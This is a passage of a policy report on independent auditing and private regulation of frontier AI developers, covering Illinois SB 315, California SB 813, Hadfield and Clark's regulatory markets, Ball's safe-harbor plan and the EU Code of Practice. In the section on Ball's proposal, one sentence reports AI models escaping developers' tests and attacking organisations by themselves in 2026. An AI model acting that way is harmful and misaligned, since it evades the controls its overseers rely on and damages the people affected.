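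NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible groups but agrees that it has not kept Altman's pledge.

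Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away, because they work for a public authority with legal powers. Yet in 2009 David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that even its staff deferred too much to the banks they supervised. METR's team has less legal protection than bank examiners but more freedom to publish.

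### Levels of assurance

A company can advertise an independent audit whether it gave the auditor a week with a chatbot or opened its records for six months. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor examines particular systems and relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's word and assesses risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor checks progressively more of the company's assumptions and systems, and at AAL-4 it can rule out significant deception by the company. The Decoder describes AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", meaning good enough for countries that do not trust one another.

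Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and recommend that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor today, however good its access, can guarantee that a determined company has not hidden something important. By these definitions, METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than Transluce's with OpenAI does.

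The levels measure how thoroughly an auditor examined a company, so a company with terrible safeguards could still score AAL-2. Buyers and officials might mistake a high level for a good result. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators that would gain clients if audits became standard, which is a reason for outside checks on auditors. The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

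### Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

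The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis that compares audit laws, describes the auditor's duties. The developer must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, and the public can read a high-level summary on the developer's website.

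Much of the audit concerns whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a company with lax risk thresholds could pass by following them. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for frontier AI.

The penalties are less certain. Before the signing, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that only the attorney general could enforce the law and that fines might reach $3 million per violation, but warned that the figure needed checking against the bill. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $3 million fine would be 0.6% of a year's revenue. The law also forbids developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting violations, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This could help auditors, since staff often know which controls are documented but not in use.

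California has created order in the AI audit market without requiring anyone to buy an audit. An early version of SB 53 required annual audits, but the legislature dropped the requirement. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, arguing that the audit industry was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards or professional discipline. That was fair, but the industry is unlikely to develop without clients, and a registry is one way to start building it.

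Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, under which a state commission is to write audit standards. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public list of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In the July version of SB 813, the commission would also set procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings, have conflicts that impair their independence or keep poor records. Suspension is a serious threat only if clients or laws require registered auditors, and Illinois could eventually create that demand. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026).

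### When the client pays

Under SB 315, each developer hires its own auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the client for ten years, but would lose it by reporting a serious failure. Hiding the failure protects $10 million of future profit. If outsiders discover one hidden failure in ten, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $100 million for reporting to be more profitable. These numbers are hypothetical, but this kind of conflict of interest has done damage in other industries.

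Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also made bad assumptions about house prices, so the payments cannot explain the whole failure.

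An earlier change in who paid the agencies gives a better measure of the effect. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared how the two agencies rated the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

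The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state's regulator to reform this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

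Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution.

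Because the trial tested all the changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed. Frontier AI is also harder to audit than chimney emissions, because two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. The Indian result therefore applies most directly to AI tests that another team can repeat.

AI evaluators that refuse payment from developers still depend on them for access. METR and Transluce take no fees from developers, but they cannot do their most valuable work unless a developer grants them access. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may not be invited back, and its donors may then have less reason to fund it. METR criticized Anthropic in May, and Anthropic still invited it in October. That is encouraging, but one case involving a company that wants a reputation for safety is weak evidence of how other developers would react.

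### Making auditors more independent

If a regulator assigns auditors at random, a developer cannot reward a lenient one with more work. The regulator could draw from a list like California's, but few auditors are qualified to assess frontier AI, and their skills differ. A biosecurity group, for example, cannot judge whether a company's network is secure, so the regulator would have to draw separately for each specialty or assign teams.

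In a pooled system, developers pay a levy into a common fund that pays the auditors. According to the California committee's summary of its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic suggested pooled or government funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. A 0.1% levy on a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, as much as the US testing center's entire budget. But pooling fees achieves little if developers still pick their own auditors, because an auditor must then please the developer to be hired again.

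Governments could also pay for the assessments or carry them out themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run system might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But auditors would then depend on politicians instead of companies, which can be just as bad for the public, as the White House showed when it ordered the US center to stop publishing its assessments.

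Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. In the earlier example, a three-year limit would cut the profit at stake from $10 million to $3 million. But each new auditor needs months to understand the company, and has to leave when it knows the systems best. As a compromise, American law requires the lead partner on a company's financial audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay.

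Legal protection for good-faith research helps researchers who test models without a developer's invitation. When they probe a public model for flaws, they can break its terms of use, lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow rules for responsible disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want legislators to provide similar protection for auditors who follow established best practices. These protections would make it harder for a company to silence critics, but they would not reveal anything about unreleased models or internal controls.

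For developers large enough to fall under SB 315, the best combination seems to be assigning auditors at random, paying them from pooled fees, and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. This combination is the closest to what worked in Gujarat, and Illinois already guarantees auditors access to the materials they need. The state would have to take the choice of auditor away from developers, which would be politically difficult but would do little harm to a developer with nothing to hide.

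## Private regulators licensed by government

A licensed private regulator writes standards for AI developers and enforces them, while a government authorises and supervises its work. This gives it a broader role than an auditor, which checks a company against standards that someone else has written. Supporters think such bodies could keep up with AI better than a public agency can, and would be more independent than a developer's own safety team. California's legislature considered a strong version of the idea in 2025, but removed most of it before the bill became law in September 2026.

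### A market for regulation

Hadfield and Clark call their version a regulatory market. They first proposed it in 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model much weaker than today's.

The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits. Every developer must buy regulation from one of them, as drivers must buy insurance but can choose the insurer. The contract binds the developer to that regulator's rules, and the government can authorise the regulator to collect fines. If a regulator fails to deliver the required outcomes, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

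For self-driving cars, the required outcome might be a maximum accident rate. One regulator might use written rules about testing, while another might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes a crash. A car company could pick either regulator and switch later. Because both regulators must meet the same limit to stay licensed, Hadfield and Clark expect them to compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much harm they tolerate.

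This division of labour, in which elected governments choose the goals and specialists find the methods, is meant to close both the democratic and the technical deficit. Hadfield and Clark doubt that a public agency could develop those methods itself, even if it could hire the engineers, because governments are bad at taking the financial risks that invention requires. A compulsory market would give investors a reason to take those risks.

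They also describe how this could work for frontier AI and biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, including those that publish their model weights, must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would award the licences. To get one, a company would have to show that its work justifies "high confidence" that even the best available attacks on a model would not help terrorists make a biological weapon. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, revise that standard as they learned more, and perhaps add numerical tests later.

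A private regulator could hold licences from several countries, each of which would set its own required outcomes. A developer could then satisfy several governments through one regulator. The United States and China would not have to agree on common technical standards, and each would license only the regulators it trusted.

### Ball's opt-in version

Some developers might accept regulation voluntarily if they got something in return. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, offers them protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits by people seeking compensation for harm. He compares AI to the telephone: nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used its lines. Ball credits Hadfield and Clark as a major inspiration. He wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of private governance.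 His proposal has seven steps:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private regulators that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
2. Developers can opt in to certification by one of these regulators, which publishes its own safety and security standards and audits each developer once a year.
3. A certified developer receives a safe harbor from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
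4. The commission periodically audits each private regulator and decides whether to license it again.
5. The safe harbor does not cover a developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private regulator can take the safe harbor away from a developer that breaks its rules.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private regulator that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

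If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. But if the model escaped from the developer's tests and attacked the hospital by itself, as happened to several organisations in 2026, the hospital could sue, because no customer had misused the model. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply in either case.

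Ball prefers a full safe harbor because it would attract the most developers, but he also suggests weaker versions. Full protection could stop at a ceiling, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, the developer might get only a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. A ceiling seems essential if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because without one the safe harbor would save a developer the most money in the worst disasters.

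### Where the two proposals differ

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers' participation** | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| **Reason to take part** | The law requires it | Protection from tort claims over misuse |
| **Government's main decision** | Which outcomes regulators must achieve | Which regulators are competent and independent |
| **Regulator's power over developers** | Rules, and fines if authorised | Rules, and loss of the safe harbor |
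| **Ground for revoking a regulator's licence** | Failure to achieve the outcomes | Negligence |
| **Scope** | Any sector that uses AI | Software from frontier developers |

Under Ball's plan, a careless developer can opt out and risk lawsuits instead. A developer with few assets has especially little reason to join, since it could not pay a large judgment anyway. The safe harbor would also be worth very little if courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse, and few developers would then submit to yearly audits to get it.

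Ball sees an advantage in letting developers choose between regulation and ordinary tort law, because he wants their choices to test some people's claim that tort law prevents harm with less interference. But the choices would show which system developers prefer, and that might well be the one that protects the public less.

The two plans also give the government different amounts of control over how much risk is acceptable. Ball would deny his commission broad rulemaking powers, to keep politicians from interfering, and would let private regulators set their own standards. He expects lawmakers could add numerical targets once they had data on harms. Until then, private bodies would decide how safe a model must be, which is the democratic deficit Hadfield and Clark wanted to remove.

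### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Under California's SB 813, the attorney general would designate private AI regulators for three years at a time, and they would certify AI models and applications. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with this plan, which Fathom sponsored.

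The plan resembled Ball's but gave companies much more protection. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification was a complete defence to a claim for compensation unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The defence protected businesses that used the model as well as its developer, and it covered reckless conduct, which Ball's safe harbor does not.

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the shield in April 2025. They gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in the certified software of its self-driving cars but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. In their example, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing businesses, pointed out that courts can already take good safety standards into account, and argued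 that bad standards should not take away victims' rights. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and two other advocacy groups asked McNerney to remove the shield.

He compromised by replacing the defence with a rebuttable presumption that covered only developers. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0.

Business groups also opposed the bill, but for reasons other than the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "acceptable mitigation of risk" too vague and said the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose regulators. TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred to build on the work of established standards bodies such as ISO.

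By January 2026 McNerney had given the attorney general's role to a new state commission, which met part of the Chamber's objection. He had also renamed the private regulators independent verification organizations (IVOs) and dropped the presumption. The consumer groups had pressed hardest against legal protection, so they were probably the main reason he dropped it. But this also removed developers' main incentive to seek certification. TechNet now complained in the Senate floor analysis that the system "lacks clear incentives".

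### How it lost its commission

The Senate passed the bill that month, but in the Assembly the IVOs lost their power to certify models. By June the bill called for the commission itself to write two sets of standards. The lower set would test whether an AI system complied with state law, and the higher set whether it went substantially beyond the law and followed the best emerging practices. IVOs would apply the higher set, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "effectively super-auditors" for that reason.

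The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and noted that the agency due to host it had opened only on 1 July. The state's Department of Technology feared that the commission's standards would conflict with its own recommendations under SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. By 24 August the commission had been dropped, and its remaining duties had passed to the existing Government Operations Agency.

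The payment rule also changed. On 24 August the bill still barred an IVO from depending financially on the company it assessed. Read strictly, this could have stopped developers from paying their own IVOs. Two days later the ban covered only operational and management dependence, and a new sentence allowed IVOs to accept payment at market rates.

This version passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0 on 30 August. Anthropic supported it because it wanted qualified outsiders to "check the homework" of AI developers. Fathom and the advocacy group Encode also supported it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, considered a separate Californian system premature.

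### The law that California got

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law includes no liability shield and creates no commission. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), application requirements and procedures for suspending IVOs. An IVO must show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to measure them. Developers can pay an IVO at market rates, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the results.

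The agency must also convene working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. The engineers can challenge one another's claims that a safeguard is impossible or too expensive. They may still agree on a standard that suits all their companies, so the outcome depends heavily on how many safety experts take part and whether the agency listens to them. The agency can add consumer groups but does not have to.

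No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury can treat the audit as evidence of care and still find the company careless. The Business Software Alliance worries that companies will feel compelled to buy audits anyway, because going without one may look bad in court. If so, that pressure may be the law's most useful effect.

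*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and links it to a recommendation from the governor's expert panel on AI. California's IVOs will be officially designated auditors. They cannot impose rules on a developer, fine it or remove a legal protection, so California has not created private regulators as either Ball or Hadfield and Clark use the term.

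Other legislatures are considering stronger versions. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help companies in court without fully protecting them. A bill introduced in Ohio would give developers a rebuttable presumption like the one McNerney dropped. (LawAI also writes that SB 813 failed, but only the bill's liability shield did.)

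### Competition in leniency

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that SB 813 could start a race to the bottom among private regulators. If one regulator requires six weeks of testing before a release and another requires two, a developer in a hurry will choose the second, and the first must relax its rules or lose business. LawAI makes a similar objection to IVOs in general and would rely on compulsory insurance instead.

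The old system of pollution audits in Gujarat showed how badly oversight can fail when companies choose and pay their auditors. Private regulators could be worse in one respect, because a lenient regulator can write an easy standard and enforce it honestly, while a lenient auditor has to misreport what it found.

Private regulators of frontier AI would have very few potential clients. If six developers were split evenly among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three companies could not support a competitive market. They also hope that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, but that advantage disappears when there are only five to eight frontier developers.

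Their main safeguard is the outcome test, under which a regulator loses its licence if its clients cause too much harm, so setting an easy standard does not help it. This should work for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to compare one regulator's clients with another's.

Ball relies more on the threat of revocation. In his example, Companies A and B both choose the most lenient regulator, and one of B's models then causes major harm. If the commission revokes the regulator's license, A loses its safe harbor along with B. Even a developer that behaves well therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

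Whether this deters anyone depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose the safe harbor is worth $500 million to a developer, and a lenient regulator saves it $20 million a year. If choosing the lenient regulator raises the yearly chance of revocation by one percentage point, the expected loss is $5 million a year, which is less than the developer saves. The chance would have to rise by more than four points to change its decision. The expected loss would be even smaller if the developer could quickly get certified elsewhere.

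A government may also hesitate to revoke a licence that protects half the industry. Ball would reserve revocation for serious misconduct, which leaves the commission with few ways to discipline a regulator that is only slightly too lenient. Hadfield and Clark include the power to suspend a licence or attach conditions to it, which would be more practical for ordinary failures.

Licensing several regulators could help the government notice such failures. It could compare their methods, and each regulator would have a commercial reason to report a rival that won clients by cheating. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share to protect competition, which would also make revoking a licence less disruptive. But regulators can collude or all relax their standards together, and comparing them would then not reveal the problem.

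Gujarat's reformers stopped letting the plants choose their own auditors. A government could likewise assign private regulators to developers, but this would also remove the competition for clients that is supposed to keep regulation cheap and inventive. Regulators could still compete for licences, with the government judging their quality. That kind of competition seems better suited to catastrophic risk, where the public has more reason to worry about weak rules than expensive ones.

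### Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lax regulator

The outcome test breaks down for the harms that matter most. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a lax one have a 1% chance. Over ten years, the lax regulator's clients still have a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe at all. A government that begins by thinking a regulator is equally likely to be strict or lax learns almost nothing from ten quiet years, which lower its estimate that the regulator is lax from 50% to 48%. It would need about 240 quiet years to bring the estimate down to 10%. (The figures are invented, but any small probabilities give a similar result.)

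If the government revokes a private regulator's licence only after a disaster, it acts too late to protect the victims, who might not even be able to sue. Under the original SB 813, the defence against lawsuits applied if the model was certified when the injury happened, so revoking the regulator's designation afterwards would not have restored the victims' claims.

In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, the required outcome is high confidence that an attack won't happen, so the experts would have to judge how well a regulator tests models instead of counting attacks. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the appeal of regulating by outcomes, because the government can no longer ignore a regulator's methods and look only at the results.

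The government can still look for more frequent signs of failure. For example, it could require every model that a regulator approves to withstand a set number of hours of expert attempts to break its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute already measures how long such attempts take. The government could also give each regulator a test model with known faults and see which ones it finds. Hadfield and Clark propose a similar test for drones, in which officials would try to break into systems that a private regulator has approved.

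The government would learn far more about a regulator from a few such tests a year than from decades without a catastrophe. But the tests cover only dangers that officials have thought of, and a regulator may learn to prepare its clients for them. The government would also need its own skilled testers. Hadfield and Clark accept that their system reduces the need for public expertise but doesn't remove it. On its present budget, the US testing center would struggle to examine several regulators and their clients' models.

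### What finance and aviation suggest

American finance has combined private regulation with public supervision for decades. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Freedman runs Fathom, so he has a stake in the comparison, but FINRA shows that a private body can write rules, inspect companies and punish them on a large scale.

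Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, and a firm that dislikes its rules cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. FINRA therefore does not show that competition between regulators works. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. This arrangement is stricter than Ball's plan, under which developers can stay out and private regulators do not need approval for each standard.

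Even so, FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, failed badly in the 1990s. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and was responsible for policing the dealers who traded there. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many leading stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for weak oversight, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

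The professors could find the problem because dealers left a huge public record of prices. If an AI regulator failed to demand good safeguards against engineered pandemics, there would be no such record. To detect the failure, outsiders would need access to test results, incident reports and the models themselves.

Hadfield and Clark draw a warning from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out much of its certification work. Before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. An independent private regulator would not be certifying its employer's product, but it could fail in the same way if nobody paid to supervise it properly.

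For frontier AI, FINRA's structure looks more promising than a market of competing regulators. A government could license a single private body, require every large developer to join, and approve its most important rules. No developer could then shop for an easier regulator, and with so few developers to regulate, the country would probably lose little by giving up competition. But developers would have only one regulator to influence, and no rival would be watching it, so public testers would have to check its work regularly.

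## Rules drafted with industry and civil society

Under co-regulation, a law sets duties, the people it affects help write the detailed rules, and a public body enforces them. Developers contribute their knowledge, as they would to a private regulator, but they cannot choose a more lenient regulator. The European Union has taken this approach furthest for frontier AI. California and New York also consulted outsiders, but their laws leave most of the details to each company.

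### From a legal duty to a detailed rule

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, poses such risks. It doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how secure the model weights must be. Legislators left those details to a code of practice and told the European Commission's AI Office to organise the drafting.

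A developer can sign the Code and use its compliance as evidence that it obeys the Act. If it refuses, it must show this by other adequate means. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the Code as a voluntary way to prove compliance that doesn't replace the law or exempt anyone from it. The Commission can question, test and fine developers whether or not they sign, but it warned that those who refused might get more questions.

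### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards. When the work began in September 2024, nearly 1,000 participants signed up, including developers, smaller businesses, academics, copyright holders and nonprofits. They commented on drafts and attended online meetings, but the experts decided what to write. After three drafts, the final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

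The drafts differed over which risks a developer must assess. The first, in November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks, weapons such as engineered pathogens, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights optional. The final Code still names only four compulsory risks, but it also requires developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Developers now need to consider automated AI research only as a capability that could contribute to other dangers, not as a separate risk.

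The final text requires independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, although Google publicly objected to outside testing in February 2025, during the drafting. Developers can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers a reason not to search very hard.

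### What the safety chapter requires

The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to those with systemic risk.

A developer that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them and compares the results with risk levels it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also secure the model's weights. By the time it releases the model, it must normally have given the AI Office a report justifying the release. Afterward, it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

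The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under SB 53, but here it must defend that choice to a regulator that can demand the evidence. The public learns much less, because the developer has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

One commitment concerns who inside the company is responsible for a risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the system works. For example, a head of product might own the risks of a launch, a risk officer might monitor them, internal auditors might check the controls, and a board committee might oversee everyone. The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing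 power. This structure resembles the Accord's four layers, but it is backed by law. The Commission published this long interpretation of one commitment 15 months after the Code, which suggests that even a detailed text leaves much open.

### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

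Meta had called an earlier draft of the Code "unworkable and technically unfeasible". Most of its closest rivals signed the final version a few months later, so either the drafters had fixed the worst problems or the requirements had been feasible all along. Mistral signed even though it had joined dozens of European companies that same month in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

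### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

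The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies can face fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

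cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, who thought talk of extinction might be marketing but added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it. On 11 September a Commission spokesman went further and said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it had never before raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

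In October the Commission was still reviewing replies and could consult a scientific panel of 60 experts. Arab48 points out that a request for information does not mean a company has broken the law. The only visible enforcement so far has been questions and warnings, which is normal for a regulator in its first months. It is not yet clear whether the Commission would recall a model that millions of Europeans use at work.

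### California's expert panel and New York's rewrite

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and asked a panel of academics to recommend an alternative. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft, took comments and issued a final report in June 2025. They favoured transparency, outside verification, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 includes most of these measures but does not require audits.

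Californians gave their views before SB 53 passed, while Europe worked out most of the technical detail after its law passed. SB 53 has no equivalent of the European Code and relies on the framework each large developer publishes. Outsiders can read more than they can under the Code, but they had no part in writing the frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature replace much of it with text modelled on SB 53. The new text dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 53, the law now requires large developers to publish and follow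 their own frameworks and to report incidents. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Technology companies had lobbied hard against the original version. The rewrite doesn't prove that Hochul gave in to them, because matching California also saves developers from following two sets of rules. But the two states could have agreed to require the same paperwork without cutting the fines by 90%.

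### The fight over a federal standard

Many companies would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws. Congress can give them that through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than Congress does, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state laws.

Congress has repeatedly declined to override state AI laws without replacing them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then sought a similar result through a December 2025 executive order. The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy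 Information Center, a nonprofit, argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state law alone.

The administration also lobbied the states directly. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

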